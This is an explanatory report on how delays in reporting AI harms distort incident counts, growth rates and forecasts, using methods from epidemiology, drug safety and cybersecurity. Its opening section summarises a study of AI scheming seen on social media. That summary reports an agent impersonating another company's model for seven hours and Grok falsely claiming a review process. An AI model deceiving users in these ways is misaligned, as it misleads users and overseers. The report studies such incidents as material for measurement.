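Social media can reveal some incidents that newspapers and regulators miss. Shaffer Shane and colleagues, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, looked for signs of scheming, which they define as covertly pursuing goals that conflict with what people intended. They collected about 3.4 million posts from X, dated October 2025 to March 2026, that mentioned AI and a possible problem and included an image or a link to a chat. They used language models to narrow these to 183,420 possible reports, and further scoring and removing duplicates left 698 incidents. The AI Incident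 Database had only a small fraction of them.

The researchers say that this kind of monitoring could provide signals within minutes, but they did not measure the delay. The user must first notice the behaviour and post about it, which can take much longer. In one case, an agent passed itself off as a different company's model for seven hours before admitting it. In another, the chatbot Grok told a user over several months that there was a review process for the user's suggested edits to an online encyclopedia, though it had no access to one.

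The evidence is also weaker than in a news report or an official filing. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored five out of nine, the lowest score that counted. People can also fake screenshots. Users of X are more likely than most people to work in technology, and many developers can't share what happens at work. Only some of the incidents caused harm, so they overlap only partly with what incident databases collect. Such posts can warn a forecaster early that a type of failure exists, but the forecaster needs another source to estimate how often it hurts people.

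### Estimating a delay distribution

The following procedure works for any incident database that includes its sources.

1. Choose the two dates that match the forecast. If the forecast relies on counts from the AI Incident Database, the delay should run from onset to the day the database adds the case. Editors may note that day but don't have to. The database publishes dated snapshots, so a forecaster can compare them to see when each incident first appeared.
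2. Write down the earliest and latest possible onset for each incident, with the sentence in the source that supports them. If there is no evidence, leave the onset blank.
3. If the delay runs to publication, use only the earliest report on each incident. The 75 vehicle incidents had 565 reports between them, and a story about a trial three years after a crash does not mean that the crash took three years to become public. It is worth searching for earlier coverage, because editors don't always start from the first article and prefer free ones to paywalled ones.
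4. Choose a maximum delay, such as three years. Keep only incidents that began at least three years before the data end, and of those, only the ones that became public within three years. Every incident then had the same time to surface. The result describes only harms that surface within three years, and the forecast should say so.
5. Sort the delays and calculate the share on record after 30 days, 90 days, one year and two years. Give the number of incidents behind each figure.
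6. Fit a curve only if the forecast needs values in between, and don't extend it past the maximum delay. A log-normal curve cannot include a delay of zero, so same-day reports need a small positive value such as half a day. If changing that value to a quarter of a day alters the forecast, use the sorted delays instead.

The forecaster can test how far to trust the estimate by repeating it with every onset at its earliest possible date, then at its latest, and again without the incidents whose only evidence of onset is the date of the first report. For incidents with no onset date, the forecaster can calculate the result as if all of them had been reported quickly, then as if all had been reported slowly. Each type of harm needs its own estimate if there are enough cases, because a combined estimate for deepfakes and biased algorithms would not describe the lag for either.

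Negative and very long delays are worth checking before they are deleted. A negative delay usually means that one of the dates is wrong, but a delay of six years may be real. Less obvious errors can also go unnoticed. Abraham and colleagues appear to date the same crash, in which a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian, to October 2023 in one place and January 2023 in another. Using the earlier date would add about nine months to the delay.

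A later snapshot of the database provides another test of the estimated delays. Suppose the estimate is that 80% of incidents are recorded within one year and 90% within two, and the database lists 80 incidents from a given month one year later. After another year, it should list about 90. If it lists 110, either the estimated delays are too short or editors have started searching harder for old incidents. The dates of the new entries' first reports can help show which explanation is right.

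## How delay distorts counts, growth rates and averages

Incident counts are least complete for the most recent period, which is the part forecasters extrapolate from. How this gap affects a forecast depends on whether the forecaster counts each harm by the date it began or by its report date, the day it was added to the record.

### Counts by onset date

Suppose that N(t) harms begin in period t, and that a forecaster consults the record at a later time T. Only a share π of these harms will ever reach the record. Those that do have had a time of T − t to get there, and the delay distribution F gives the share that needs no longer than that. So:

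- harms on record = π × N(t) × F(T − t)

F is small for harms that began last week and close to 1 for harms that began long ago. Counts for the newest periods therefore always look low, even if the harm hasn't changed. The formula assumes that π and F are the same for every period and that the database records when each harm began.

Suppose 100 harms begin in year 1, 200 in year 2 and 400 in year 3, spread evenly within each year, and all of them are eventually recorded (π = 1). Delays are exponential, so a harm not yet recorded has the same chance of being recorded in the next month however long ago it began. The share of harms recorded within time u of onset is then F(u) = 1 − e^(−u/m), where m, the mean delay, is one year.

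At the end of year 3, a harm from the middle of that year has had six months to surface, so the probability that it has surfaced is F(0.5), or 39%. The average probability for harms throughout year 3 is 37%. The same calculation gives 77% for year 2 and 91% for year 1.

| Year | Harms that began | Share on record at the end of year 3 | Count by onset year | Count by report year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
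| 1 | 100 | 91% | 91 | 37 |
| 2 | 200 | 77% | 153 | 114 |
| 3 | 400 | 37% | 147 | 242 |

A harm that doubles every year seems to have levelled off when cases are counted by the year they began, and the plateau is still there after another year of data. If 800 harms begin in year 4, the record at the end of that year shows 97, 183, 307 and 294 for years 1 to 4. The count for year 3 has doubled since the end of year 3, but growth now seems to stop in year 4. A plateau that moves forward with each data update is probably caused by delay.

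To see how much growth a delay can hide, divide the count for one year by the count for the year before:

- apparent growth = true growth × (share on record for the newer year ÷ share for the older year)

In the example, the apparent growth ratio is 2 × (37% ÷ 77%), or 0.96, an apparent fall of 4%. With these delays, any harm that grows less than about 2.1-fold in the last year will appear to shrink. The ever-recorded share π cancels out of this ratio. If only three quarters of harms ever surfaced, the counts would be lower, at 69, 115 and 110, but the ratios between them would be the same.

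The effect on rates can be worse, because usage figures may arrive on time while reports of harm arrive late. Suppose that use of the system also doubles, from 1 million conversations to 2 million and then 4 million, and the true rate stays at 100 harms per million. Dividing recorded harms by conversations gives 91, 77 and 37 per million, so the system appears to have become much safer. Abraham and colleagues correct for delay before dividing by exposure, which avoids this error to the extent that their delay estimates are right.

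### Cancer registries

First counts also fall short in records far more complete than any AI incident database. US cancer registries file each case under its year of diagnosis, which corresponds to onset here, and publish the first count about two years later. *Impact of Reporting Delay and Reporting Error on Cancer Incidence Rates* (Clegg, Feuer and colleagues, 2002) compared those first counts with later ones for five cancers. The first counts included between 88% and 97% of the estimated final number, and the registries took between 4 and 17 years to receive 99% of the cases. For example, they first counted 1,817 cases of melanoma, a skin cancer, diagnosed in 1981, but by 2000 they had counted 2,048 for that year.

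Cancer rates change slowly, so even small shortfalls like these can distort a trend. Among white men, the unadjusted melanoma rate appeared flat or falling after 1996, with a best estimate of −4.2% a year (confidence interval −11.1% to +3.3%). After Clegg and colleagues adjusted for late and mistaken reports, the rate showed a rise of 4.1% a year since 1981, with no downturn.

Delay can also exaggerate a real decline. Early figures showed lung cancer rates among white men falling by 4.1% from 1982 to 1983. Researchers had expected a decline because fewer men smoked, so they had no reason to doubt the figure. Later data raised the rates for both years, but raised the 1983 rate more, which reduced the fall to 1.9%.

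According to the National Cancer Institute's *Cancer Incidence Rates Adjusted for Reporting Delay*, the cancer count for the most recent year is generally about 4% below its eventual total. Counts of AI harms usually grow faster than cancer counts, but they also fall much further below their eventual totals.

### Counts by report date

A forecaster can instead count harms by the year in which they enter the record. Each year's reports then include both new and older harms. Suppose that harms double each year, and that half enter the record at once and the other half exactly a year later. If 200 harms began last year and 400 this year, this year's reports cover 200 of this year's harms and 100 of last year's, or 300 in total. Next year, 800 harms begin and the reports cover 400 + 200 = 600. Reports also double each year, but their number is always three quarters of the number of new harms.

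For the general case, let harms grow at a steady rate g, so that their number multiplies by e^g each year. Yearly doubling means g = 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. (Using g = 1 because the number rises by 100% is an easy mistake.) Let f be the density of F, which describes how common each length of delay is. The reports that arrive today with a delay of u come from harms that began u ago, when new harms were fewer by a factor of e^(−gu). Adding up all the possible delays gives:

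- reports today = π × harms beginning today × ∫e^(−gu) f(u) du

The integral sign, ∫, stands for a sum over every delay from zero upwards. The sum doesn't depend on today's date, so it is a constant, and reports grow at exactly the same rate as harms. But reports understate the level of any growing harm that is reported late, because e^(−gu) is less than 1 for every positive delay, which makes the constant less than 1.

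For exponential delays, f(u) = (1/m) e^(−u/m). Multiplying by e^(−gu) gives (1/m) e^(−(g + 1/m)u), and the area under that curve is (1/m) ÷ (g + 1/m), which simplifies to 1/(1 + gm). With yearly doubling and a mean delay of one year, the factor is 1/1.693, or 0.59. As many harms are reported today as were beginning about nine months ago.

*Estimation in emerging epidemics* (Britton and Scalia Tomba, 2018) derives the same factor for cases of disease and shows that it also gives the share of all events so far that are on record. With steady doubling and these delays, 41% of all harms to date are therefore missing from the record, and that share stays the same however long the record runs. Without exponential growth, the share would not stay constant. If 100 harms began each year, about 100 would be missing at any time, which is 10% of the total after ten years and 2% after fifty.

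To test how well such a factor works, Britton and Scalia Tomba simulated 1,000 epidemics resembling the 2014 West African Ebola outbreak. By the time health authorities in the simulation had learned of 4,500 cases, about 1,900 more people had been infected but not yet reported. The reported share averaged 0.70, almost exactly what the formula predicted, and fell between 0.68 and 0.72 in 95% of the runs. However, the simulation used a fixed delay distribution and a steady growth rate, and forecasters of AI harms usually have to estimate both from poor data.

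### The mean delay is not enough

The factor depends on the shape of the delay distribution as well as its mean. If every harm took exactly one year to surface, the factor for yearly doubling would be 0.5 instead of 0.59. Britton and Scalia Tomba show that for gamma distributions, a common family of delay curves, the factor falls as the delays become more alike, if the mean stays the same.

Delays in reporting AI harms vary widely, so using only the mean delay can give a very different estimate of the share of incidents reported so far than using the full distribution. Abraham and colleagues fitted a log-normal curve to the delays for autonomous-vehicle incidents, with a mean of about 490 days. For a harm that doubles yearly, the formula 1/(1 + gm), where g is the growth rate and m is the mean delay, gives a reported share of 0.52. Integrating over the full curve gives about 0.84, because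 the few very slow incidents raise the mean far more than they reduce the number of reports. A forecaster who used only the mean would think that nearly half of the reports were missing, when the curve implies about a sixth.

### Comparisons between kinds of harm

Delay also distorts proportions when the things being compared surface at different speeds. Early in an epidemic, dividing deaths by cases understates the fatality rate, because some patients who will die are still alive. Britton and Scalia Tomba work through an Ebola-like example in which cases double every 20 days and deaths occur an average of nine days after the case is reported. The ratio is then 24% below the true fatality rate.

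Delay can also distort a breakdown of AI incidents by type. Suppose deepfake fraud and biased hiring tools cause equally many incidents, and both double every year. Fraud is recorded immediately, while hiring cases are recorded after an exponentially distributed delay that averages one year. Hiring reports then arrive at 59% of the rate of fraud reports, so fraud makes up 1 ÷ 1.59, or 63%, of the total. If both harms stopped growing, fraud's share would fall back to 50% over the next few years, and an analyst could mistake this for a shift from fraud to hiring bias.

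### The average delay among known cases

A forecaster who suspects that harms are missing and looks up how long past cases took to surface will find an average that is too short, because right truncation leaves out harms that have not surfaced yet.

Take the steady-growth example again. Delays of length u appear among the reported cases in proportion to e^(−gu) f(u), so the longer the delay, the more it is under-represented. For exponential delays, the average among reported cases is m/(1 + gm). With m = 1 and yearly doubling, that is 0.59 years instead of 1. (It matches the factor for the level only because m is 1. With a mean delay of two years, the factor is 0.42 and the observed average is 0.84 years.)

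In the three-year example, the average observed delay is even shorter, 0.51 years, because no harms began before year 1, so none can surface after a long delay. A forecaster who took 0.51 years as the true mean would conclude that 56% of year 3's harms were on record, when the real share is 37%. Scaling up the 147 known harms on that basis gives 262, which removes less than half of the gap between the known count and the true total of 400.

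Park, Akhmetzhanov and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating epidemiological delay distributions for infectious diseases*, give the exact form of the bias for harms that began at the same time t. Among those recorded by time T, a delay of length u has density f(u) ÷ F(T − t), and no delay can exceed T − t. In the example, the known harms from year 1 took an average of 0.77 years to be discovered, those from year 2 took 0.57 and those from year 3 took 0.28. These averages make discovery appear to be speeding up rapidly, although every harm had the same delay distribution.

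Grouping cases by the year they were reported does not solve the problem. This year's reports include many recent harms with short delays because more harms began recently. Epidemiologists call this effect dynamical bias. Park and colleagues show that, under steady exponential growth, it shortens the observed delays by the same amount as right truncation does. Both effects describe the same shortfall, and Charniga, Park and colleagues (2024) warn in *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* that correcting for both makes the estimated delay too long.

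The size of the bias depends on how fast harms grow compared with how long they take to be detected. Charniga and colleagues report that ignoring truncation can halve the estimated mean delay in a fast-growing epidemic with long delays. In the formula for exponential delays, the estimate is halved when gm = 1. They also cite an analysis of early COVID-19 data in which the average time from infection to symptoms was 3.49 days before correction and 4.69 days after. Based on the uncorrected estimate, catching 99% of cases would have required a quarantine of 10 days, rather than the 14 days implied by the corrected one.

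The effect was much smaller in the Ebola epidemic in Sierra Leone. Park and colleagues found that even during the fastest growth, truncation shortened the average time from first symptoms to a test by only about half a day. The epidemic grew slowly relative to a delay of a few days. AI harms detected within days, such as deepfakes that quickly make the news, may also need little correction, but the distortion could be severe for harms that take much longer to detect, such as those from a biased scoring tool.

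When harms are declining, old cases make up more of the reports, so a forecaster who counts harms by report date would overestimate both how much harm is occurring and how long it takes to surface. For example, if harms fall by a fifth each year for long enough, and delays are exponential with an average of one year, the reports exceed the new harms by 29% and their average delay is about 1.3 years.

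### When a stable delay leaves growth intact

Many forecasts need only the growth rate. If the delay distribution is stable, reports grow as fast as harms, so the forecaster can count by report date and ignore the delay. The counts will be too low, but by the same proportion every year. A low π doesn't matter either, provided it stays constant.

The argument is correct if growth is exponential at a constant rate and has lasted a long time relative to the delay, and if the delay distribution and the share of events that eventually come to light don't change. *Forward-looking serial intervals correctly link epidemic growth to reproduction numbers* (Park, Sun and colleagues, 2020) sets out these assumptions for the equivalent problem in epidemics.

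A new kind of harm does not meet the last condition. In the three-year example, the counts by report year are 37, 114 and 242. They triple from year 1 to year 2 because year 1 has no older harms to report. Growth falls to 2.1-fold in year 3 and is very close to the true doubling by year 4. The mean delay in this example is one year, and longer delays would exaggerate growth for longer.

Growth measured by report date is also slow to show a change. Suppose that the number of new harms has doubled every year for a long time and then levels off at 100 a year. At that point, reports are arriving at a rate of 59 a year. The rate rises to 85 after one year and 94 after two. Because reports grow by 44% in the first year after harms level off, a forecaster could conclude that a safety measure had no effect when it had stopped the growth immediately.

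The argument avoids that problem if the forecaster counts harms by onset instead of report date and compares the years at the same age, using old copies of the database. In the example, the record held 37 of year 1's harms at the end of year 1, 74 of year 2's at the end of year 2, and 147 of year 3's at the end of year 3. Before rounding, these counts double exactly each year. Each is the same share of the true number, about 37%, so the share cancels out of the growth rate. The comparison requires the same delays, the same π and a similar spread of harms within each year, but not steady growth or a long history.

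Delays can change over time. In Sierra Leone, the average delay from symptoms to a test rose from about 5 days early in the epidemic to about 7 days, then fell to 5.9, perhaps because testing capacity was overloaded for a time. Those shifts were larger than the bias from truncation. Delays in finding AI harms could also shift when search effort or reporting rules change, so forecasts need to account for these shifts separately.

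The AI Incident Database lists some harms by onset date and others by report date. If the harms in the three-year example were split evenly between the two groups, the yearly counts would be 64, 134 and 195, and growth would seem to slow from 2.1-fold to 1.5-fold. The formulas for onset dates and report dates apply only if the forecaster first separates the two groups.

These problems affect widely quoted figures. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 362 incidents in the database for 2025, up from 233 for 2024, a rise of 55%. But the database keeps adding incidents to past years, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) points out. If both counts came from the same copy of the database, there had been an extra year to add incidents from 2024. If that copy held 90% of the incidents the database will eventually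 list for 2024 and 75% of those for 2025, the rise in the final counts would be 86%. If each count instead came from a copy made equally soon after the year ended, 55% could be right for recorded incidents. A forecaster who uses the comparison needs to know the dates of both copies.

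## What drug safety shows about late discovery

Most AI products are too new to show how often a harm takes ten years to surface, but many medicines are old enough. The data on medicines are also censored rather than truncated, because researchers can follow every drug in a group from approval onwards.

### How a drug's harms come to light

Before a drug is approved, companies test it on too few people to find rare harms. *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* (Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues, 2026) examined 498 medicines that the EU approved between 2011 and 2023. Companies had studied a median of 1,787 patients per medicine before approval, or 333 for rare-disease medicines. If a drug causes liver failure in 1 of every 10,000 patients, a group of 1,787 has only a 16% chance of including even one case, and doctors could easily blame that case on something else.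 Trials are also short. Most of the main trials behind US approvals lasted six months or less, according to KFF Health News' *Nearly 1 In 3 Recent FDA Drug Approvals*.

After approval, much of the evidence about a drug's harms comes from spontaneous reports, which doctors, patients and companies send to a regulator when they suspect that the drug has hurt someone. Many harms go unreported. *Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications* (Lasser, Allen and colleagues, 2002) cites an estimate that fewer than 10% of adverse reactions reach the voluntary reporting system of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

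Analysts then search the reports for signals, meaning reactions that appear unusually often with one drug. Suppose that 4% of the reports on a new drug mention liver damage, compared with 1% of the reports on all other drugs. That fourfold difference is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't by itself prove that the drug causes liver damage. Analysts can run this test without knowing how many people take the drug, so it would be useful for AI systems with poor usage figures. But it would miss a fault that all the compared products share.

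If the signal holds up, the regulator can publish a safety communication, change the label, add a boxed warning (the most prominent kind on a US label) or have the drug withdrawn. These steps can come long after the discovery. In 1983, the heart drug timolol received a boxed warning about stopping treatment suddenly. Two related drugs, metoprolol and atenolol, received the same warning in 1985 and 1987. Using the labels to date the discovery would therefore give a different year for each drug.

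### The Kaplan–Meier method

Lasser and colleagues followed 548 new drugs that the FDA approved from 1975 to 1999. By 2000, 56 of them (10.2%) had gained a new boxed warning or left the market for safety reasons. They estimated that a new drug had a 20% chance of either outcome within 25 years. The raw share is lower because many of the drugs were still new. One approved in 1998, for example, had been on the market for about two years.

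To allow for this, the researchers used the Kaplan–Meier method. Five invented drugs are enough to show how it works.

| Drug | Years followed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | Warning |
| B | 3 | No warning yet |
| C | 5 | No warning yet |
| D | 8 | Warning |
| E | 10 | No warning yet |

Two of the five drugs have a warning, so the raw share is 40%. This treats B and C as safe for the full ten years, although nobody has seen their later years. The Kaplan–Meier method looks only at the times when a warning occurred, and asks what share of the drugs still being followed got past each one:

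- At year 2, analysts are following all five drugs and one receives a warning, so 4/5 get past.
- At year 8, they are following only D and E, and one receives a warning, so 1/2 get past.
- The estimated chance of ten years without a warning is 4/5 × 1/2 = 40%, so the chance of a warning is 60%.

In general, the chance of having no warning by time t is

- S(t) = the product of (1 − d/n) over every warning time up to t

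where d is the number of drugs that receive their first warning at that time, and n is the number that analysts were following just before it. B and C count towards n at year 2 but not at year 8. Dropping them from the start would give two warnings among three drugs, or 67%. That is too high, because it ignores the years in which B and C had no warning.

The method assumes that drugs followed only briefly will turn out like those followed for longer. If newer drugs are riskier, the estimate is too low. The later part of the curve also depends on very few drugs. In the example, the step at year 8 is based on two drugs, and only drugs from 1975 could contribute a 25th year to the estimate by Lasser and colleagues. The method can't correct for harms that nobody ever recognises, because the data list those drugs as having no warning.

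A hospital could use the same calculation for its list of AI tools. A tool retired after one year without a known incident would count as followed for one year. But if staff retired it because they had noticed bad results and not reported them, the estimated risk for the remaining tools would be too low.

### How long the warnings took

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 71 (32%) had at least one withdrawal, boxed warning or safety communication. The first came a median of 4.2 years after approval, and for the middle half of the affected drugs it came between 2.5 and 6.0 years after.

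The share of drugs with a safety event depends heavily on what counts as one. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) also counted additions to the ordinary warnings on the label. Of 52 cancer drugs that the FDA had approved early on limited evidence, 69% had a safety action, after a median of 2.2 years, but only 11.5% gained a new boxed warning. In *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs*, 69% of rare-disease drugs had a safety-related label change and 14.5% had a serious one.

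Longer studies also usually find longer delays, because slow cases have time to appear. In the 2002 study, half of all new boxed warnings and withdrawals came within seven years of approval. Lasser and other colleagues later extended the list to 748 drugs approved up to 2009. According to The Hospitalist, half of the boxed warnings in that study came after a drug had been on the market for 12 years. The two figures are not exactly comparable, because the first includes withdrawals.

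Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, started from withdrawn drugs instead of approved ones. They searched for the first published report of the reaction behind each withdrawal. That report appeared a median of eight years after launch, and the first withdrawal in any country came a median of six years after the report. For drugs launched after 1960 the medians were four and three years, and the whole interval from launch to withdrawal had a median of ten. (The medians of two intervals don't have to add up to the median of the whole.)

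Lasser and colleagues, by contrast, found that half of US withdrawals came within two years of a drug's introduction. Their study included only 16 withdrawals, and a drug from the late 1990s could be among them only if it was withdrawn quickly. The worldwide list could include much slower withdrawals, such as that of a drug launched in 1965 and withdrawn in 2005.

| Study | Drugs | Interval | Result |
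|---|---|---|---|
| Lasser and colleagues | 548, approved 1975–1999 | Approval to new boxed warning or withdrawal | 20% within 25 years (estimate); half of changes within 7 years |
| Downing and colleagues | 222, approved 2001–2010 | Approval to first withdrawal, boxed warning or safety communication | 30.8% within 10 years; median 4.2 years |
| Mooghali and colleagues | 52 cancer drugs, approved 2011–2020 | Approval to first safety action, including ordinary warnings | 69%; median 2.2 years |
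| Onakpoya and colleagues | 462, withdrawn 1953–2013 | Launch to first report | Median 8 years (4 if launched after 1960) |
| Same study | Same drugs | First report to first withdrawal | Median 6 years (3 if launched after 1960) |

The detection lag runs from the first harm to its discovery, and none of these intervals matches it. Approval usually comes before the first harm, and a regulator's action comes after the discovery, so the time from approval to action is usually longer than the lag. The time from launch to first report is closer to the lag, but the first report may contain only one doctor's suspicion. Better dates are hard to find. *Performance of the Self‐Controlled Case Series With Active Comparators* notes that little information exists on when reactions were added to drug labels, and even less on when anyone first noticed a signal.

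It is also unclear how much of the delay comes after the first report. *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers* looked at a small group of very serious reactions, which researchers first described in print a median of 7.5 years after approval. In ten cases, the revised warning came in the same year as that publication or the year after, so most of the wait for those reactions came before the first publication. Withdrawals followed much more slowly in the worldwide study, perhaps because regulators and companies find it easier to add a warning than to remove a drug.

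### Whether discovery became faster

Onakpoya and colleagues found that the more recently a drug was launched, the sooner the first report of harm appeared, which they attribute mainly to better monitoring. They may be right, but their data would show shorter delays even if monitoring had never improved. A drug launched in 2005 is on their list only if it was withdrawn by 2013, so its first report can't have taken longer than eight years.

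In *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues (2026) avoided much of this problem by following every drug for at least five years. They studied 560 drugs approved from 2001 to 2019, before and after a 2007 law gave the FDA more power to monitor drug safety. Of these drugs, 23% had a withdrawal, a new or stronger boxed warning, or a safety communication. The law made no statistically clear difference to the time until the first action. But among drugs with an action in their first five years, the median time to the first action fell from 3.1 years before the law to 1.8 years after it.

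The study's other figures suggest that this fall came more from a drop in later actions than from faster discovery. Before the law, about 5 of every 100 drugs had an action within two years and 21 within five. Afterwards, at least 7 had one within two years, but only 14 within five. Early actions became slightly more common, while actions in years three to five fell by more than half, which also lowers the median. The FDA may have acted sooner on problems that it would previously have reached in year four. The newer drugs may also have been safer, or their slower harms may still be undiscovered. AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* reports the researchers' caution that they did not design the study to show cause and effect.

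Searching harder may also uncover more harms. In the study of cancer drugs, 12 of the 13 drugs for which the FDA had required follow-up studies with a safety analysis later had a safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. However, the FDA may have required those analyses because it was already worried about the drugs.

### Early peaks and publicity

In 1984, J.C.P. Weber described how British reports of side effects from anti-inflammatory painkillers increased for two years after a drug's launch and then declined. Later researchers generalized this into a rule called the Weber effect. A forecaster who accepts the rule would expect fewer reports in year three even if the drug was hurting just as many people.

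Weber himself made the narrower claim that the decline in reports came from mild reactions, while reports of serious ones stayed fairly constant. Under British guidelines at the time, doctors were also supposed to watch new drugs especially closely for the first two years.

Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues (2014), in *The Weber Effect*, tested the rule on 334,984 reports for 62 drugs approved in the US from 2006 to 2010. Reports typically increased for about nine months and then stayed level. Of the 42 drugs with enough data, only six showed a significant decline after the second year. The study had no figures on use, so reports per patient may have fallen as more patients took the drugs. But it cites another study that adjusted for use and also found no Weber effect. Four of the five authors also worked for a drug-safety data firm, which had an interest in showing that the reports were reliable.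 More recently, *Diverging Safety Signals* found the effect for one of three drugs for spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. The effect is real for some drugs, but forecasters shouldn't assume it for a new one.

Publicity can also prompt reports. *Stimulated Reporting* (Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues, 2014) compared reports before and after FDA alerts on 100 drugs. For 43 of the drugs, it also tested a sham alert, an invented date five quarters before the real one. Reports increased by at least half in the short term for seven drugs after the real alert and for seven after the sham one.

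The comparison is less reassuring for the reactions that the alerts named. Over a year, reports of these reactions fell by a median of 5% after real alerts but rose by 59% after sham ones. The year after a sham alert is the year before the real one, so the 59% rise probably reflects the build-up of reports that led the FDA to issue a warning. This makes it a poor baseline that could hide an effect of publicity.

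Studies of single drugs have found such effects. The same paper cites an Australian study in which reports linking a sleep medicine to amnesia and abnormal behaviour during sleep became more common after media coverage. *Prescribing trends and spontaneous reporting patterns of adverse drug reactions* attributes a rise in German reports on ADHD medicines in 2017 and 2018 to new reporting duties, and suggests that they fell in 2022 because people were reporting vaccine reactions instead. AI incident databases rely on journalists, so publicity could affect them more than it affects drug reports, but the drug studies can't show by how much.

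### Where the comparison with AI fails

A drug sold in 2010 has the same active ingredient in 2020, so ten years of use provide evidence about one product. AI developers keep changing their products. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o, for example, was in use for only a few days. A forecaster who measures time from the product's launch may be relying on years of evidence about versions that nobody uses any more. Measuring from each update instead leaves most versions with a few months of data, too little for a Kaplan–Meier curve to show harms that take longer to appear.

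Developers also reuse one model in many products, such as a hiring tool, a tutoring app and a chatbot, each of which can harm different people. Drug researchers can often use prescription records to estimate how many people took a medicine. But *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) points out that there is no standard way to track AI use and its consequences.

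Patients usually know that they took a pill, and their doctor can ask about it, but a rejected job applicant may never learn that software screened the application. Harms that people can't trace to software in this way could take longer to discover than harms from drugs.

Other differences could make AI harms easier to detect than drug harms. A popular chatbot has hundreds of millions of users, so a harm that affects 1 in 10,000 of them would soon hurt many people. Its operator may also keep logs of what it told them. Stored records can reveal possible harms later. *Performance of the Self-Controlled Case Series* used British medical records from 1997 and 1998 to compare patients' health while they were taking a drug with their health at other times. It found 14 signals, five of which concerned reactions that were not on the drug labels at the time. An AI company could search its old logs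 in a similar way, if it had kept them.

AI products with few users are more likely to resemble drugs for rare diseases. In the study by Doernberg and colleagues, rare-disease drugs approved after October 2013 took about eight times as long to reach a first safety action as other drugs approved in that period, though the true figure could be anywhere from 2 to 28 times. The researchers' explanation, quoted in AJMC, is that problems are harder to detect when few patients use a product.

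### Adverse-event reporting for AI

Several researchers want governments to collect reports of AI harms much as they collect reports on drugs. Gailmard and colleagues reviewed US reporting systems in health, transport and digital security. They propose requiring the main AI developers to report a short list of severe events, and letting users and other companies report anything else voluntarily. The FDA's drug system similarly requires reports from manufacturers and accepts voluntary ones from doctors and patients. The proposal would also legally protect people who report, and would send reports on AI medical devices to the FDA's existing systems.

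Dixon and Frase (2024) draw a different lesson from medicine in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*. They argue that because healthcare relied on voluntary reporting, some incidents went unrecorded and analysts could not compare the data. They therefore want one set of minimum requirements across all sectors and an independent agency to investigate major incidents. They would also add a separate channel for reports from journalists and the public.

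Both proposals combine mandatory and voluntary reports, but they differ on how broad the mandatory duty should be at first. Gailmard and colleagues fear that a broad duty would overwhelm regulators with poor reports. A short list of harms that must be reported would also give forecasters more consistent counts. However, nobody can list an unforeseen harm in advance, so early warnings of new problems would depend on voluntary reports, where under-reporting is worst.

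Neither plan alone would produce a base rate, since reports supply the number of harms but not the amount of use. For forecasting, the report form should also have separate fields for when the harm began and when someone recognised it, and accept a range of dates. *Reverse translation of adverse event reports* found that event dates in the FDA's database cluster on the first day of each month, and even more on the first day of each year, presumably because many reporters know only the month or the year.

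### Drug figures that a forecaster can borrow

The most useful result for AI is the distribution of delays that Downing and colleagues found. The median was 4.2 years, and the middle half ranged from 2.5 to 6.0 years. This distribution suits AI products that resemble drugs, such as a medical tool that rarely changes and whose errors look like ordinary illness. It should be one scenario among several, because it measures the time to a regulator's action and leaves out harms that had not surfaced when the study ended.

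Suppose a hospital has used such a tool for three years without a known problem. A forecaster had estimated, from other evidence, a 40% chance that the tool had a serious fault that would eventually be discovered. If such faults come to light as slowly as drug safety problems, about a third would be known by now. Of 100 similar tools, 40 would have a fault, and 13 of those faults would already be known. That leaves 27 faulty tools among the 87 with no known fault, so the three years lower the forecaster's estimate only from 40% to 31%. If nearly all such faults were discovered within a year, three years without a known problem would bring the estimate close to zero.

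Forecasters can use the four years from launch to first report, for drugs launched after 1960, as a second scenario for the time to discovery. This figure comes only from drugs that were later withdrawn, so it is weak evidence about milder harms. The three or six years from first report to withdrawal should not be applied to AI, because a company can sometimes undo an update in a day.

The shares of drugs with warnings are not base rates for AI either. They range from about 10% to 69%, depending on the definition and the length of follow-up. Withdrawal rates look more stable. Lasser and colleagues estimated that 4% of new US drugs would be withdrawn within 25 years, and *How safe are new drugs?* found that 4.2% of the drugs Canada approved from 1990 to 2009 had been withdrawn. But regulators often disagree about individual drugs, and 39% of the products on the worldwide list were withdrawn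 in only one country. Withdrawal rates therefore reflect regulators' decisions as well as how dangerous the drugs were.

The estimate that fewer than 10% of drug reactions are reported is also wrong for π, the share of harms that ever enter the record. It is based on individual patients, while an AI incident database may record thousands of victims as one incident. If a drug hurts 1,000 people and doctors report 50 of the cases, 95% are missing, but the 50 reports may be enough to reveal the danger.

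## What cybersecurity shows about late discovery

Software flaws resemble faults in AI systems more closely than drug reactions do, and researchers can often date them better. Open-source projects usually keep a history of every code change, so someone who knows which lines caused a flaw can look up the day a programmer added them.

Security studies measure three delays that are easy to confuse. Suppose a programmer introduces a flaw in March 2019, an intruder uses it to enter a company's network in March 2024, the company notices in June, and its customers learn of the breach in October. The flaw sat in the code for more than five years, and customers learned of the breach four months after the company did, but only the three months when the intruder went unnoticed are a detection lag.

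### How long flaws stay in code

In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long prioritized security. They collected 140 flaws reported between May 1998 and November 2005, then searched old versions of the code to find where each first appeared. Of these, 87 (62%) were already present in the first version they studied, and half of those were reported more than 2.6 years after that version's release.

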